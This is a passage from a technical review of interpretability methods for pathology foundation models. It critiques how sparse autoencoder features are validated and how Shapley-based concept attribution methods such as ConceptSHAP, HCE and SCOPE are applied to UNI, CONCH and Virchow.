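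The perfect score for the other 50 is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Pathologists define diagnostic classes largely by appearance, so a panel drawn almost entirely from one class will tend to look uniform to them. And 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

*Histoscope*'s abstract also reports that the pathologists judged 82% of feature panels monosemantic overall. This cannot refer to the 88 features in the table, because 82 of 88 is 93%. There may have been 100 panels, including 12 decoys, all of which the pathologists rejected, or the percentage may count each pathologist's verdicts separately. The abstract gives neither the number of panels nor the agreement between the two raters. Even high agreement could arise by chance, since two raters who each accepted 93% of panels at random would agree on 87% of them.

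The 88 features are less than 0.2% of the dictionary, so the acceptance rate may not hold for the rest.

### Why the strongest patches flatter a feature

These panels normally show the patches that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 20 patches of mucus and an activation of 1 on 400 patches of various other tissue. The panel would show only mucus, and any pathologist would rightly call the panel monosemantic. But mucus accounts for only a third of the feature's total activation (200 of 600).

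The panel is a fair summary of the feature if the head uses max pooling, because only the strongest patch affects the output. But if a linear head averages over patches, two thirds of the feature's contribution comes from patches that nobody looked at.

One remedy is to score the feature over all its activations. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) did this for prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the architecture of its glands. The SAE has 2,048 features and takes as input UNI2-h tokens averaged over squares about 32 micrometres wide. Three pathologists had outlined growth patterns such as cords of tumour cells or cribriform glands (masses of tumour cells with holes through them) on each tissue sample. Zafeiriou and colleagues then trained the SAE further to predict those outlines, which assigned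 69 of its features to six growth patterns. These features got their names from the pathologists' labels, so researchers didn't have to name them after training, as they do with an ordinary SAE.

For each token, they take the share of the three readers who marked a pattern there. Their measure, lift, is the average of this share weighted by the feature's activation, divided by the unweighted average. If mucus covered a tenth of all the tissue in the example above, the weighted average would be 0.33 and the unweighted average 0.1, for a lift of 3.3. A feature that fired only on mucus would have a lift of 10. Our feature would also have a lift of 10 if we judged it only by its top 20 patches.

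On 203 held-out samples, the sets of features had lifts between 2.0 (poorly formed and fused glands) and 5.0 (cords). The highest possible lift is larger for rarer patterns, so comparing the lifts of one feature is safer than comparing patterns with each other. All 16 features named after well-formed glands had their highest lift for that pattern. The same was true of only 3 of the 12 features named after solid groups of tumour cells, and only 1 of the 5 named after comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour nest). Most of the features in each of these two sets are also in the set for cords, because the readers often drew these patterns in the same places. A feature's name can therefore be imprecise even when training has pushed the feature towards it.

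### Themes in random sets

The other weakness of panels is that people can find a theme in almost any set of images. Twelve random patches of bowel may well all contain some glands and inflammation, so "inflamed glandular tissue" would describe them adequately. Researchers can address this by mixing in panels of random patches and measuring how often raters accept them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared features with random sets of images when scoring them, although they used CT and MRI scans and no human raters. They trained SAEs on 909,873 images, using embeddings from BiomedParse, a biomedical encoder, and DINOv3, a general one. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most strongly and measured how much the organs visible in one image overlapped with those in another. They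 compared this with the average overlap in 100 random sets of ten images.

In dictionaries of 8,192 features, 3,682 features for BiomedParse and 3,577 for DINOv3 beat the random average. This is an easy standard to meet, since about half of all random sets would meet it too. Some of the features that fell short may never fire, but the count still suggests that the best features in a dictionary are a poor guide to the typical one.

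Wesp and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They scored each dictionary by its ten best features, combining the overlap of organs with how few organs were involved. The random network scored between 0.038 and 0.202, depending on the SAE's settings, while DINOv3 scored between 0.356 and 0.714. BiomedParse scored between 0.036 and 0.394, so at its worst settings it did no better than the random network. The SAEs still explained up to 91.5% of the variance in the random network's embeddings.

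### A language model as the judge

Two pathologists can rate dozens of features but not tens of thousands, so Wesp and colleagues tried an automatic judge. They took the 20 images that activated a feature most strongly and picked five that differed as much as possible, so that near-identical slices of one patient wouldn't make the task too easy. MedGemma 27B, a medical model that processes images and text, described what the five had in common, with the help of metadata such as the scan type and the patient's age. A separate run of the same model then received the five images and five descriptions, one written for this feature and four for others, and ranked the descriptions by how well they fit the images.

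It put the right description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. Guessing would get 20 right.

A forced choice improves on asking pathologists whether a panel is monosemantic because its chance level is known. It also tests a specific name, whereas two raters can agree that a panel shows one thing and disagree about what that thing is. But the test is easier than it sounds, because Wesp and colleagues judged only the 100 features with the best monosemanticity scores in each dictionary and took the wrong answers from the descriptions of randomly chosen features. Many of those features presumably involved other parts of the body, so "axial CT of the abdomen" can be chosen even if the feature responds to something much narrower, such as the edge of the liver.

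The bigger problem is that the model judged each description on the same five images used to write it. A description can fit those images perfectly and fail on the feature's weaker activations, as happened with the mucus panel. A harder test would use some images to write the description and others to check it, including images on which the feature is weak or inactive. Wesp and colleagues call their evidence proxy-based and name expert evaluation as a key next step, which *Histoscope* takes for pathology.

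### Checking names against gene expression

Pathologists' and image models' assessments of a feature both depend on how its patches look, so gene expression is a more independent standard. BioScore, the benchmark in which Vilars and colleagues matched groups of SAE features to maps of marker genes, shows that a cell name can fit a feature only loosely.

For the 27 cell identities also tested with supervised probes, the best-matching group correlated with the gene map at between 0.21 and 0.37 on average, depending on the encoder. The probes, which can use the whole embedding, reached 0.33 to 0.54. So the embeddings contain a good deal of information about cell types that no single group of features captures. Even if "the T-cell group" is the best available name for a group, that group may miss much of what the encoder represents about T cells.

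The fit varies widely between identities. For the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas, the matched groups from Virchow, UNI and H-Optimus-1 correlated with the gene map at 0.66 to 0.71, while those from models trained on photographs reached only 0.06 to 0.12. Mast cells and CD56+ natural killer cells had no good match in any encoder. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to dominate the embedding of a whole patch.

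For T cells and B cells, the two main kinds of lymphocyte, models trained on photographs had feature groups that matched about as well as those of the pathology encoders. PathAI's own encoder was not in the comparison, but the result weakens the claim that its lymphocyte features are unique. The supervised probe, however, identified T and B cells better from the pathology encoders than from the photograph models. Pathology training therefore seems to add information about lymphocytes, but not as one clean group of features.

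BioScore can't replace the pathologists. A cribriform gland is an arrangement of cells with no marker genes of its own in the benchmark, so a feature that identifies these glands well would get no credit. The standard also depends partly on visual judgment, because a pathologist checked the gene maps against the stained tissue.

It also emphasises strong activations, though less than a panel does. Vilars and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which gives more weight to patches with a lot of the cell type. They had tried a rank correlation, but it favoured groups that were mildly active across much of the tissue.

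### Do the same features come back?

SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds, and so different starting weights, can learn different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose showed this in 2025, in work that Zafeiriou and colleagues cite. If the feature for dense lymphocytes appears in one run but not in the next, it may be one of several possible ways to divide up the embedding rather than a unit that the encoder uses. The card that mnhcorp published with the Histoscope SAE lists a single seed, 42, so the pathologists' verdicts apply to the features of one run.

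Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs per encoder and found that BioScore hardly changed. Its standard deviation across seeds was between 0.003 and 0.014, far below the average gap of 0.126 between pathology and photograph models. The ranking of the 11 encoders was similar from seed to seed (average Kendall's τ of 0.83), and most changes in rank were among the six strongest. Halving or doubling the dictionary size or the number of active features also changed little.

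This is reassuring about the benchmark, but less so about individual features. The score is an average of best matches, so two dictionaries with quite different features could get the same score if their best matches were about equally good. Testing the features themselves would require pairing them across two runs and checking whether the paired features point in the same direction and fire on the same patches.

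Zafeiriou and colleagues came closer to this with their maps of growth patterns. Each map adds up the activations of the features assigned to one pattern. They repeated the assignment seven times, four from the same SAE and three from independently trained SAEs. They tested each map on samples whose readers had no part in that run's training.

| Growth pattern | Features | AUC over seven runs |
|---|---|---|
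| Cords | 15 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.938–0.946 |
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.919–0.924 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.898–0.900 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759–0.763 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719–0.860 |

Five of the six maps barely changed. The exception was the map for comedonecrosis, as expected for the pattern with the fewest and least specific features.

However, the labels explain much of this stability. Every run used the pathologists' outlines to adjust the SAE and select its features, so any dictionary that retained the information could be made to produce a similar map. Zafeiriou and colleagues similarly conclude that the named patterns depend on the data and labels rather than on one particular dictionary. The stability is good evidence that UNI2-h represents cribriform glands, but not that an SAE trained without labels would find a cribriform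 feature in repeated runs.

Features can also be tested across images and text. A feature that stands for a concept should fire on both a picture of the thing and a sentence about it. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that handles images and text, by training a single dictionary on both its image patches and its words. On a score of how consistently a feature keeps to one meaning, features in one layer averaged 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images. In one example, a feature for park benches also fired on the grass.

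Liao and colleagues then added a penalty that encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of the image. In the same layer, the overlap between features and the objects they were supposed to represent rose from 0.516 to 0.594. In an earlier layer, the proportion of features whose image and text explanations agreed rose by 4.3%. Language models wrote and compared those explanations. Image-and-text models often gave poor descriptions when asked to summarise a feature directly, so Liao and colleagues had one model describe the images and another draw the conclusion.

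CONCH could undergo a version of this test, but UNI and Virchow2 could not, because they have no text encoder.

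## Hierarchical Concept-based Explanation: Shapley values for UNI, CONCH and Virchow

Even when a pathologist confirms that a feature responds to cribriform glands, we still don't know how much those glands contributed to a particular diagnosis. Attribution methods try to measure this by dividing the credit for a prediction among parts of the input or of the representation. In 2025, three researchers in Tianjin and Hong Kong applied one such method, the Shapley value, to UNI, CONCH and Virchow, and called their version Hierarchical Concept-based Explanation (HCE). The meaning of HCE's scores depends on how it removes a piece of tissue from an image and which model it then runs.

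### The Shapley value and two glands

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions and each coalition S earns a payoff v(S). For an image classifier, the players could be the glands in a patch, and v(S) could be the predicted probability of a tumour when only the glands in S are visible. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

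Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the amount i adds by joining S. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds over all joining orders.

Suppose a patch contains two glands, A and B, and either is enough for a tumour call. The score is 0.1 with neither gland and 0.9 with one or both. Whichever gland is added first raises the score by 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each gland's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, which is 0.4. Yet removing one gland from the complete patch leaves the score at 0.9.

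Two other heads would give the glands exactly the same values:

| Head | Score with neither | With one | With both | Shapley value of each gland | Drop when one gland is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either gland is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The glands add up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both glands are necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

So we can't tell from a value of 0.4 whether losing the gland would change the diagnosis. The first row is a realistic case, because with max pooling, a slide with two equally suspicious patches keeps its score when it loses one.

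The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way to divide the credit that satisfies four axioms. The values add up to the total gain (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8), interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game. None of the axioms concerns the effect of removing one player from the full set. A player with a value of zero can still have an effect, because helping some coalitions and harming others can average out to zero.

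### ConceptSHAP: values for directions in a representation

Researchers have applied Shapley values to "concepts" in two different ways. In one, the players are directions in the network's internal representation, similar to the directions in an SAE's dictionary. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version as ConceptSHAP.

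They split a network into a first part that computes a representation and a second part, h, that turns it into a prediction. In pathology these would be the encoder and the head. For each input they compute how strongly the representation points along each concept's direction, discard weak responses and keep only these concept scores. A small extra network, g, then tries to turn the scores back into a representation that h can use. The completeness of a set of concepts is

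η = (accuracy of h on the output of g − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance)

For example, if chance is 50%, the original model reaches 90% and the concept scores alone reach 86%, the completeness η is (86 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.9. ConceptSHAP uses η as the payoff in Shapley's formula, so its values divide up the accuracy on a whole dataset, or on one class, rather than the score of a single image.

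Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and removing one concept can reduce it from 1 to 0. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model checks whether an odd number of m concepts are present, where each is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether m − 1 of the concepts are present can still only guess the model's output, so completeness is 0 for any m − 1 concepts and 1 for all m. Each concept then has a ConceptSHAP value of 1/m.

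The score is similar to the check of running a head on an SAE's reconstruction, except that Yeh and colleagues train g to produce the correct labels rather than to reproduce the original representation. Suppose the earlier toy head computes 2c, where c stands for abnormal-looking nuclei, and folds are more common in tumour patches. If g receives only the concept score for folds, it can learn to output a high c whenever that score is high. The head will then often be right, and the fold concept gets credit for completeness even though the original head ignores folds. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) acknowledge in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that concepts can predict the label through spurious correlations, and that even a random direction carries some predictive information.

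ConceptSHAP did well where the correct concepts were known. In one test, images contained up to 15 kinds of shape, but only five determined the labels. Users who looked at the image parts closest to each discovered direction identified all five. With four other concept-finding methods, they identified an average of 2.75 to 3.9.

A second test shows how far a concept's credit can differ from its effect. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts, with a completeness of 0.97, in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average score, which had been 0.516 before the addition (higher is more positive).

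| Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, even, too | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| love, character, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The concept with the most credit ("not, even, too") moved the score by 0.152, while one with less credit ("worst, awful, waste") moved it by 0.413. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsher one misses. It would then contribute more to accuracy across the dataset, which is what credit measures, even though its phrases have less effect on the score of any one review.

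The four values also add up to 0.90, but the first axiom requires 0.97, so they are presumably approximations. In principle, every coalition needs its own g. That is manageable for four concepts, which have 16 coalitions, but infeasible for all 3,072 features in PathAI's dictionary without heavy sampling.

### Explain Any Concept: values for pieces of an image

In the other version, the players are regions of one image. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses Segment Anything (SAM), a general model that outlines the objects in a photograph, and treats each outlined piece as a player. The payoff of a coalition is the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer when the other pieces are masked. The resulting value applies only to one piece of one photograph, such as a dog's head, because the method has no direction that represents "dog's head" across images.

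Shapley values are slow to compute. With n pieces there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and even a random sample of them requires running a large network many times. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 samples, which would have taken over 24 hours per image with the original classifier, a ResNet-50.

They therefore trained a small surrogate model for each image. Its input is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces of the image are visible. To get training data, they masked random combinations of pieces and recorded the real classifier's outputs on the masked images. The surrogate learned to predict those outputs from the ones and zeros alone. Each image needs its own surrogate because piece 3 may be a head in one photograph and a wheel in the next. The surrogate's last layer is a frozen copy of the classifier's, so it only has to learn to predict the features that enter that layer. Processing an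 image this way took about four minutes.

The copied layer greatly improved the explanations. Sun and colleagues tested them by masking the pieces one at a time, from the highest value to the lowest, and measuring the area under the classifier's probability curve (deletion AUC). A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. On ImageNet photographs, the area was 12.5% with the copied layer and 32.9% without it. A simple linear surrogate came close to the full method, at 14.1%.

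This is only indirect evidence that the surrogate imitates the classifier well. A direct test would compare the two models' outputs on masked images the surrogate had not seen in training. Sun and colleagues mention in their introduction that surrogates can be unfaithful for this reason, but the ablation study reports only areas and processing times.

They also asked six graduate students which of eight explanations was easiest to understand. At least two of the three raters agreed on 184 of 200 images, and they preferred Explain Any Concept on 137 of those. People evidently like explanations that follow the outlines of objects, but the survey didn't measure whether the classifier relied on those objects.

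### How HCE adapts the method to tissue

SAM finds whole objects well in photographs but does less well on tissue, where structures overlap and no single object dominates. *Explain Any Pathological Concept* (Xu, Hou and Chen, 2025) therefore uses specialist models to find the structures first. HoVer-Net finds cells, a U-Net trained on colon images finds glands, and a brightness threshold separates tissue from background. HCE draws a box around each structure and gives the boxes to SAM2, the successor to SAM, which traces the final outlines. Each image then has three separate sets of players, called cells, units and regions. An average image has 286 cells, 4 units (mostly glands) and 2 regions.

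The classifier is a frozen encoder with one trained layer on top. For each level, HCE trains a two-layer surrogate on 1,000 on/off vectors, as in *Explain Any Concept*, and then estimates each segment's Shapley value by sampling coalitions. A "ShapMap" colours segments with positive values red to yellow and those with negative values blue to white.

Xu and colleagues describe the task as separating normal colon from adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. The images come from Chaoyang, a dataset that Zhu, Chen and colleagues built for *Hard Sample Aware Noise Robust Learning for Histopathology Image Classification* (2021), a paper on training with unreliable labels. Xu and colleagues report 1,404 adenoma images for training and 840 for testing, but the dataset's public listing, *Chaoyang*, gives those numbers for adenocarcinoma, which is invasive cancer, and gives 664 and 273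 for adenoma. The counts for normal tissue match (1,111 and 705). The classifier that HCE explains was therefore probably trained to detect cancer, so "abnormal" is a safer name for its positive class.

The difference matters for the gland level because glands in an adenoma are crowded but usually still recognisable, while an invasive cancer may fuse them or break them up. A gland-finding model may therefore have little to outline in invasive cancer, the tissue that matters most.

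There is also some doubt about which version of UNI the study used. Xu and colleagues cite the original paper but describe the training data of UNI2-h, and the same mix-up appears in other papers.

### The cell-level accuracy

The first set of results gives the accuracy of each encoder at each level:

| Level | UNI | CONCH | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2.02% | 8.33% | 3.09% |
| Units | 86.78% | 98.21% | 87.14% |
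| Regions | 97.14% | 99.04% | 94.16% |

Random guessing would get about half of a two-class task right, so a lack of information cannot explain an accuracy of 2%. All nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 840, the number of abnormal test images (UNI's 2.02% is 17 of 840). They do not fit the full test set of 1,545. "Accuracy" here must therefore be the share of abnormal images that the model still classifies as abnormal, and at the cell level the models classify nearly all of them as normal.

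Xu and colleagues do not specify what input the models received in this test. Most likely, the encoder received images in which only the segments of one level were visible. In that case, all three heads classify an abnormal image as normal when it is reduced to its cells. The other possibility is that the percentages describe the surrogates, which would mean that the cell-level surrogates misclassify more than 90% of abnormal images. Either way, there is little reason to trust a map that shows which cells made an image look abnormal.

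The paper attributes the rise in accuracy with scale to the added context in larger regions, but larger segments also leave more of the image intact. Cells cover less area than glands, and the tissue region covers nearly everything except bare glass. To separate context from area, one could reveal randomly placed blobs with the same total area as the cells and compare the accuracy with that obtained by revealing the cells.

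The table also lacks baseline accuracies for intact images and for normal ones. A head that classified everything as abnormal would score 100% at every level. CONCH's lead could therefore reflect a better grasp of tissue, as Xu and colleagues conclude, or a greater tendency to output "abnormal" when part of the image is missing. Accuracy on the 705 normal test images could distinguish these explanations.

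### Two readings of deletion AUC

The second set of results gives the deletion AUC for the abnormal images:

| Level | UNI | CONCH | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 88.04% | 80.54% | 74.51% |
| Units | 47.74% | 74.31% | 43.93% |
| Regions | 47.76% | 61.80% | 30.56% |

Sun and colleagues used this area to measure the quality of an explanation, with lower being better. Xu and colleagues treat it as a property of the encoder. They interpret a high area as "composability", meaning that the model combines evidence from many places, and a low area as "separability", meaning that it relies on a few. Under this interpretation, UNI integrates many cells, CONCH integrates larger structures, and Virchow depends on single segments.

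The area under the curve can't measure both the model's composability and the explanation's accuracy without a further control. Suppose an image has four glands, and its score is 0.9 when intact and 0.1 when all four are masked. We mask the glands one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them. If only gland A matters and the explanation ranks it first, the score drops at the first step and the area is 0.2. If the explanation wrongly ranks A last, the area is 0.8. If instead any one of the four glands is enough to keep the score at 0.9, the score doesn't drop until the last gland is masked, so the area is 0.8 in any order. An area of 0.8 could therefore mean that the model is composable or that the explanation ranks the glands backwards.

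Deleting the segments in random order would help distinguish these cases. When only gland A matters, a random order gives an area of 0.5 on average, which differs from both 0.2 and 0.8. When any gland is enough, a random order gives 0.8, the same as the explanation's order. Innani and colleagues similarly recommend checking that removing highly ranked regions hurts performance more than removing low-ranked ones. HCE reports neither comparison.

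Xu and colleagues interpret UNI's cell-level deletion AUC of 88.04% as strong composability, but a model that ignores the cells can score as high as one that integrates them. The deletion test starts from the intact image, so the tissue between the cells evidently stays visible, and UNI's prediction hardly changes as the cells disappear. In the accuracy test, the cells alone were almost never enough for an abnormal result. Together, these results suggest that UNI's head barely depends on the segmented cells, because they are neither sufficient nor necessary for its prediction.

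At the region level, the problem is that the curve has too few steps. With two regions, it has only three points: the intact image, the image without its higher-valued region, and the image without either region. The middle point contributes with a weight of one half to the area, and the other two with a weight of one quarter each. The last point may be little more than the head's response to a blank image, which has no medical meaning and could easily differ between encoders. If one head returns 0.4 for a blank image and another returns 0, the first has an area 0.1 larger even if their other two values are the same.

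Xu and colleagues suggested in their reply to the conference's reviewers that the differences might come from the encoders' training methods, DINOv2 and iBOT. But UNI and Virchow were both trained with DINOv2, so this can't explain the gap between them, which is 13.5 percentage points for cells and 17.2 for regions.

### Which model the values describe

Exact Shapley values require the payoff of every coalition. With 286 cells there are about 10⁸⁶ coalitions, so the values have to be approximated. But 4 units form only 16 coalitions, and 2 regions form 4. At these levels, one could run the encoder itself on every masked version of the image, about 20 in total, and calculate the Shapley values exactly. Some images have more than four glands, but even ten glands form only 1,024 coalitions, about the number of rows in the surrogate's training set.

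The surrogate saves no computation here. Four units have only 16 possible on/off vectors, and a random set of 1,000 will almost certainly include all of them. If HCE trains the surrogate by running the encoder on these masked images, as *Explain Any Concept* does, it already has every payoff it needs, and the surrogate replaces those 16 known values with estimates.

The accuracy of those estimates is unknown. Xu and colleagues write that the surrogate achieves "competing prediction accuracy", but they give no figure for its agreement with UNI, CONCH or Virchow on masked images. The paper also describes the surrogate as a two-layer linear network that shares the classifier's final layer, while the reply to reviewers describes a non-linear network whose final layer is "not shared". This discrepancy matters because sharing that layer made a large difference to the results on photographs.

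Linearity matters in cases like the two glands. Two linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to one. Each gland could then only add a fixed amount to the score before the final conversion into a probability, and the surrogate could not represent the rule that either gland is enough. With equal weight on all four combinations, the closest fit gives 0.19 with neither gland, 0.81 with one and 0.99 with both, where the true scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. When both glands are present, removing one lowers the surrogate's score by 0.18 but does not change the real model's. The Shapley values are still 0.4 each in both models, so correct Shapley values do not prove that the surrogate behaves like the encoder.

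Sampling may add another error. According to the reply, HCE draws coalitions from a binomial distribution with p = 0.5, so each segment is present half the time. Taken literally, this makes all coalitions equally likely, whereas Shapley's formula makes all coalition *sizes* equally likely. The difference matters once there are three or more segments. Suppose an image has four glands and any one is enough to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9. The Shapley value of each is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Under binomial sampling, a gland raises the score only if the other three are absent, which happens one time in eight, so its estimated value is 0.8/8 = 0.1. The four estimates add up to 0.4, half of the total gain. This quantity is the Banzhaf value, which does not satisfy the axiom that the values add up to the total.

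With 286 cells, the coin tosses almost always leave between 125 and 160 visible. HCE would therefore measure what a cell adds to an image that has already lost about half of its cells. If Xu and colleagues drew the surrogate's training vectors in the same way, the surrogate also had no examples of nearly complete images, which are the most like real tissue. It would have to learn the effects of 286 cells, each effect probably tiny, from only 1,000 examples. If the cells shared a gain of 0.8 equally, each would have a value of about 0.003, and a small error could make a positive value negative.

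That weakens HCE's comparison of the three encoders, which counts how many segments have positive values for both models in a pair. Xu and colleagues found little overlap at the cell level and suggest that the models have not learned a consistent set of cellular features, but noise in the signs would also reduce the overlap. At the upper levels, most segments with positive values for UNI also had positive values for CONCH. But if CONCH gave positive values to three of four glands, 75% of UNI's positive glands would be expected to match by chance. Comparing the values themselves would be more informative than comparing their signs.

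### Masked tissue and what remains visible

Even exact Shapley values computed with the real encoder would depend on what replaces a missing segment. An encoder can't process an image with a piece missing, so HCE has to fill the gap, and the paper doesn't specify how. None of the three encoders was trained on tissue images from which software had cut out individual cells. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar warn that, in concept explanations generally, masking can produce inputs unlike any in the data, for which the model's output may be arbitrary.

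HCE's results suggest that this happens. Accuracy on abnormal images falls from 97% to 2% when only the cells are visible. The cells may be uninformative, or the encoder may be responding mainly to the filler, which would cover most of the image. The results in the table don't distinguish between these explanations.

Masking can also remove too little. If we fill a gland's outline with a flat colour, the silhouette still shows its shape and size, which pathologists use to recognise abnormal glands. A head that relies on gland shape could still respond to the masked gland, and the gland's Shapley value would then be too low.

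Innani and colleagues advise against blank or solid-colour masks in pathology. They suggest blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, which keeps the texture plausible. But a blurred gland still has its approximate shape, and the neighbouring tissue might contain abnormal cells. Still, if a gland's value stays about the same under all these replacements, it probably doesn't depend on any one of them. With 16 coalitions per image, repeating the unit-level analysis with three kinds of filler would take only 48 encoder runs per image.

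They also caution that Shapley-based methods alone do not establish that a region influences the output. HCE does mask tissue, which is a real intervention if the encoder processes the masked image, but the values come from the surrogate's responses to lists of ones and zeros. One still has to change a highly ranked gland and run UNI to find out whether that gland affects the output of UNI's head.

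### Is a segmented gland a concept?

MICCAI, the conference that published HCE, makes its reviews public. One of the three reviewers objected to the title, arguing that pathological concepts are things like nuclear atypia (abnormal-looking nuclei), mitotic activity, distorted glands and necrosis, while HCE's "concepts" are only outlines of cells, glands and tissue. A Shapley value for an outline shows where the important area is but not which visual property made it important.

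Xu and colleagues replied that they meant visual concepts, which they define as semantically meaningful parts of an image. They argued that knowing which areas a model focuses on helps clinicians judge whether that focus is reasonable, and promised to explore more clinically relevant concepts in future work. The reviewer was not persuaded and voted to reject. Another reviewer also found the reply unconvincing but thought the paper's strengths outweighed its weaknesses, and the third reviewer was satisfied. Two of the three meta-reviewers then voted to accept, and the third repeated the objection about concepts.

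Like any method that blanks out regions, HCE removes a gland's nuclei, mucus and stain together, so its Shapley values can't be assigned to any one of them. The values therefore aren't attributions to concepts in the sense used for SAE features.

Xu and colleagues are right that locations can be useful to clinicians. If most of the credit went to bare glass or a pen mark, a pathologist would know at once that something was wrong, without needing to know which property of the pen mark mattered. But a map that highlights the tumour gives much weaker reassurance, because a head that relies on the tumour's stain colour would highlight the same place. The paper claims that CONCH mainly focuses on truly pathological regions, but it supports this with only a few example images and doesn't measure how much the maps overlap with a pathologist's outlines.

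Answering the reviewer's question would require a different intervention on the same segments, such as replacing a gland's nuclei with normal ones while keeping its outline and stain, then running the encoder again. A drop in the score would suggest that it depends on the nuclei in particular. Masking the whole gland cannot show this because it removes the outline and stain too.

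## Attributing whole-slide and gene-expression predictions to concepts

In 2026, three research groups started from a trained predictor, as HCE does, but tried to name the tissue properties behind the predictor's output. They were more interested in how two groups of tumours differ under the microscope than in one patient's result. Pathologists often don't know what these visible differences are when the groups differ by a mutation or a virus.

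### A vocabulary of 989 phrases

In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explain slide classifiers in pathologists' vocabulary, which they took from Quilt-1M, a collection of about a million images with captions from teaching videos. Their software extracted the noun phrases and merged variants of the same term, and a language model removed diagnoses and anything not visible in tissue. It kept "signet ring cell", for example, but removed "carcinoma", because otherwise the explanation of a cancer classifier might just be the name of the cancer. The 989 most frequent phrases became the standard vocabulary.

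To match phrases to tissue, they used PathGen-CLIP-L, which, like CONCH, embeds images and text in one space. The simplest score for a phrase is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the patch's. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) used such scores with a short vocabulary for each task. Its classifiers reached AUCs above 0.9 on Camelyon16 and on PANDA, a set of prostate biopsies, and over 85% of the 20 top-ranked patches lay within the tumour.

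Cosines become unreliable as the vocabulary grows, because many phrases have similar embeddings. Suppose "lymphocytes" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "plasma cells" has (0.8, 0.6). A patch that contains only lymphocytes and has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) would still have a cosine of 0.96 with "plasma cells".

Lazard and colleagues therefore used SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues developed in 2024 for general image-and-text models. For an embedding z, it finds amounts uₖ, all zero or positive, that minimise

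‖z − Σₖ uₖcₖ‖² + 2λ Σₖ uₖ

This is the loss of an L1 sparse autoencoder, except that the phrases' text embeddings cₖ replace the learned directions, so every direction has a name. In the example, with λ = 0.1, the solution is a weight of 0.9 for lymphocytes and exactly 0 for plasma cells. A positive weight on plasma cells would reduce the error slightly but increase the penalty by more.

### From phrases to a slide's score

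The classifier is an ordinary attention-pooling head with a linear final layer. It pools the patch embeddings without transforming them, so the slide's vector lies in the same space as the patch embeddings and SpLiCE can decompose it directly. Lazard and colleagues call this version SCOPE. For an average slide of 12,040 patches, SCOPE took 5.5 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 66.5 seconds for decomposing every patch.

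The slide's score then splits exactly into

S = Σₖ uₖ(cₖ·w) + ρ + b

Like an SAE feature, phrase k contributes uₖ(cₖ·w), the amount present times the head's response to that direction. The residual ρ is what the phrases don't explain.

These terms can add up to the score even when the concept names are wrong. Suppose the head in the example has weights (3, 1) and b = 0, so the patch scores 2.6. Lymphocytes contribute 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34, which leaves a residual of 0.26. If we delete "lymphocytes" from the vocabulary, SpLiCE gives the patch a coefficient of 0.86 for "plasma cells". Plasma cells then contribute 0.86 × 3.0 = 2.58 and leave a residual of only 0.02, so the wrong phrase accounts for more of the score than the right one did.

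Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, so Lazard and colleagues subtract the average of each kind before comparing them. The phrases therefore describe how a slide differs from an average patch, and ρ contains the average itself as well as the error of fit. When they dropped ρ and classified slides from the phrases alone, the ranking of the slides was mostly preserved. The mean AUC over seven tasks fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, although for a molecular subtype of breast cancer it fell from 0.92 to 0.86. The scores themselves shifted enough that the usual cut-off sometimes no longer worked without recalibration.

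SCOPE also takes the attention weights as given, so a fold gets no credit for drawing attention away from a small tumour.

### Rediscovering the textbook

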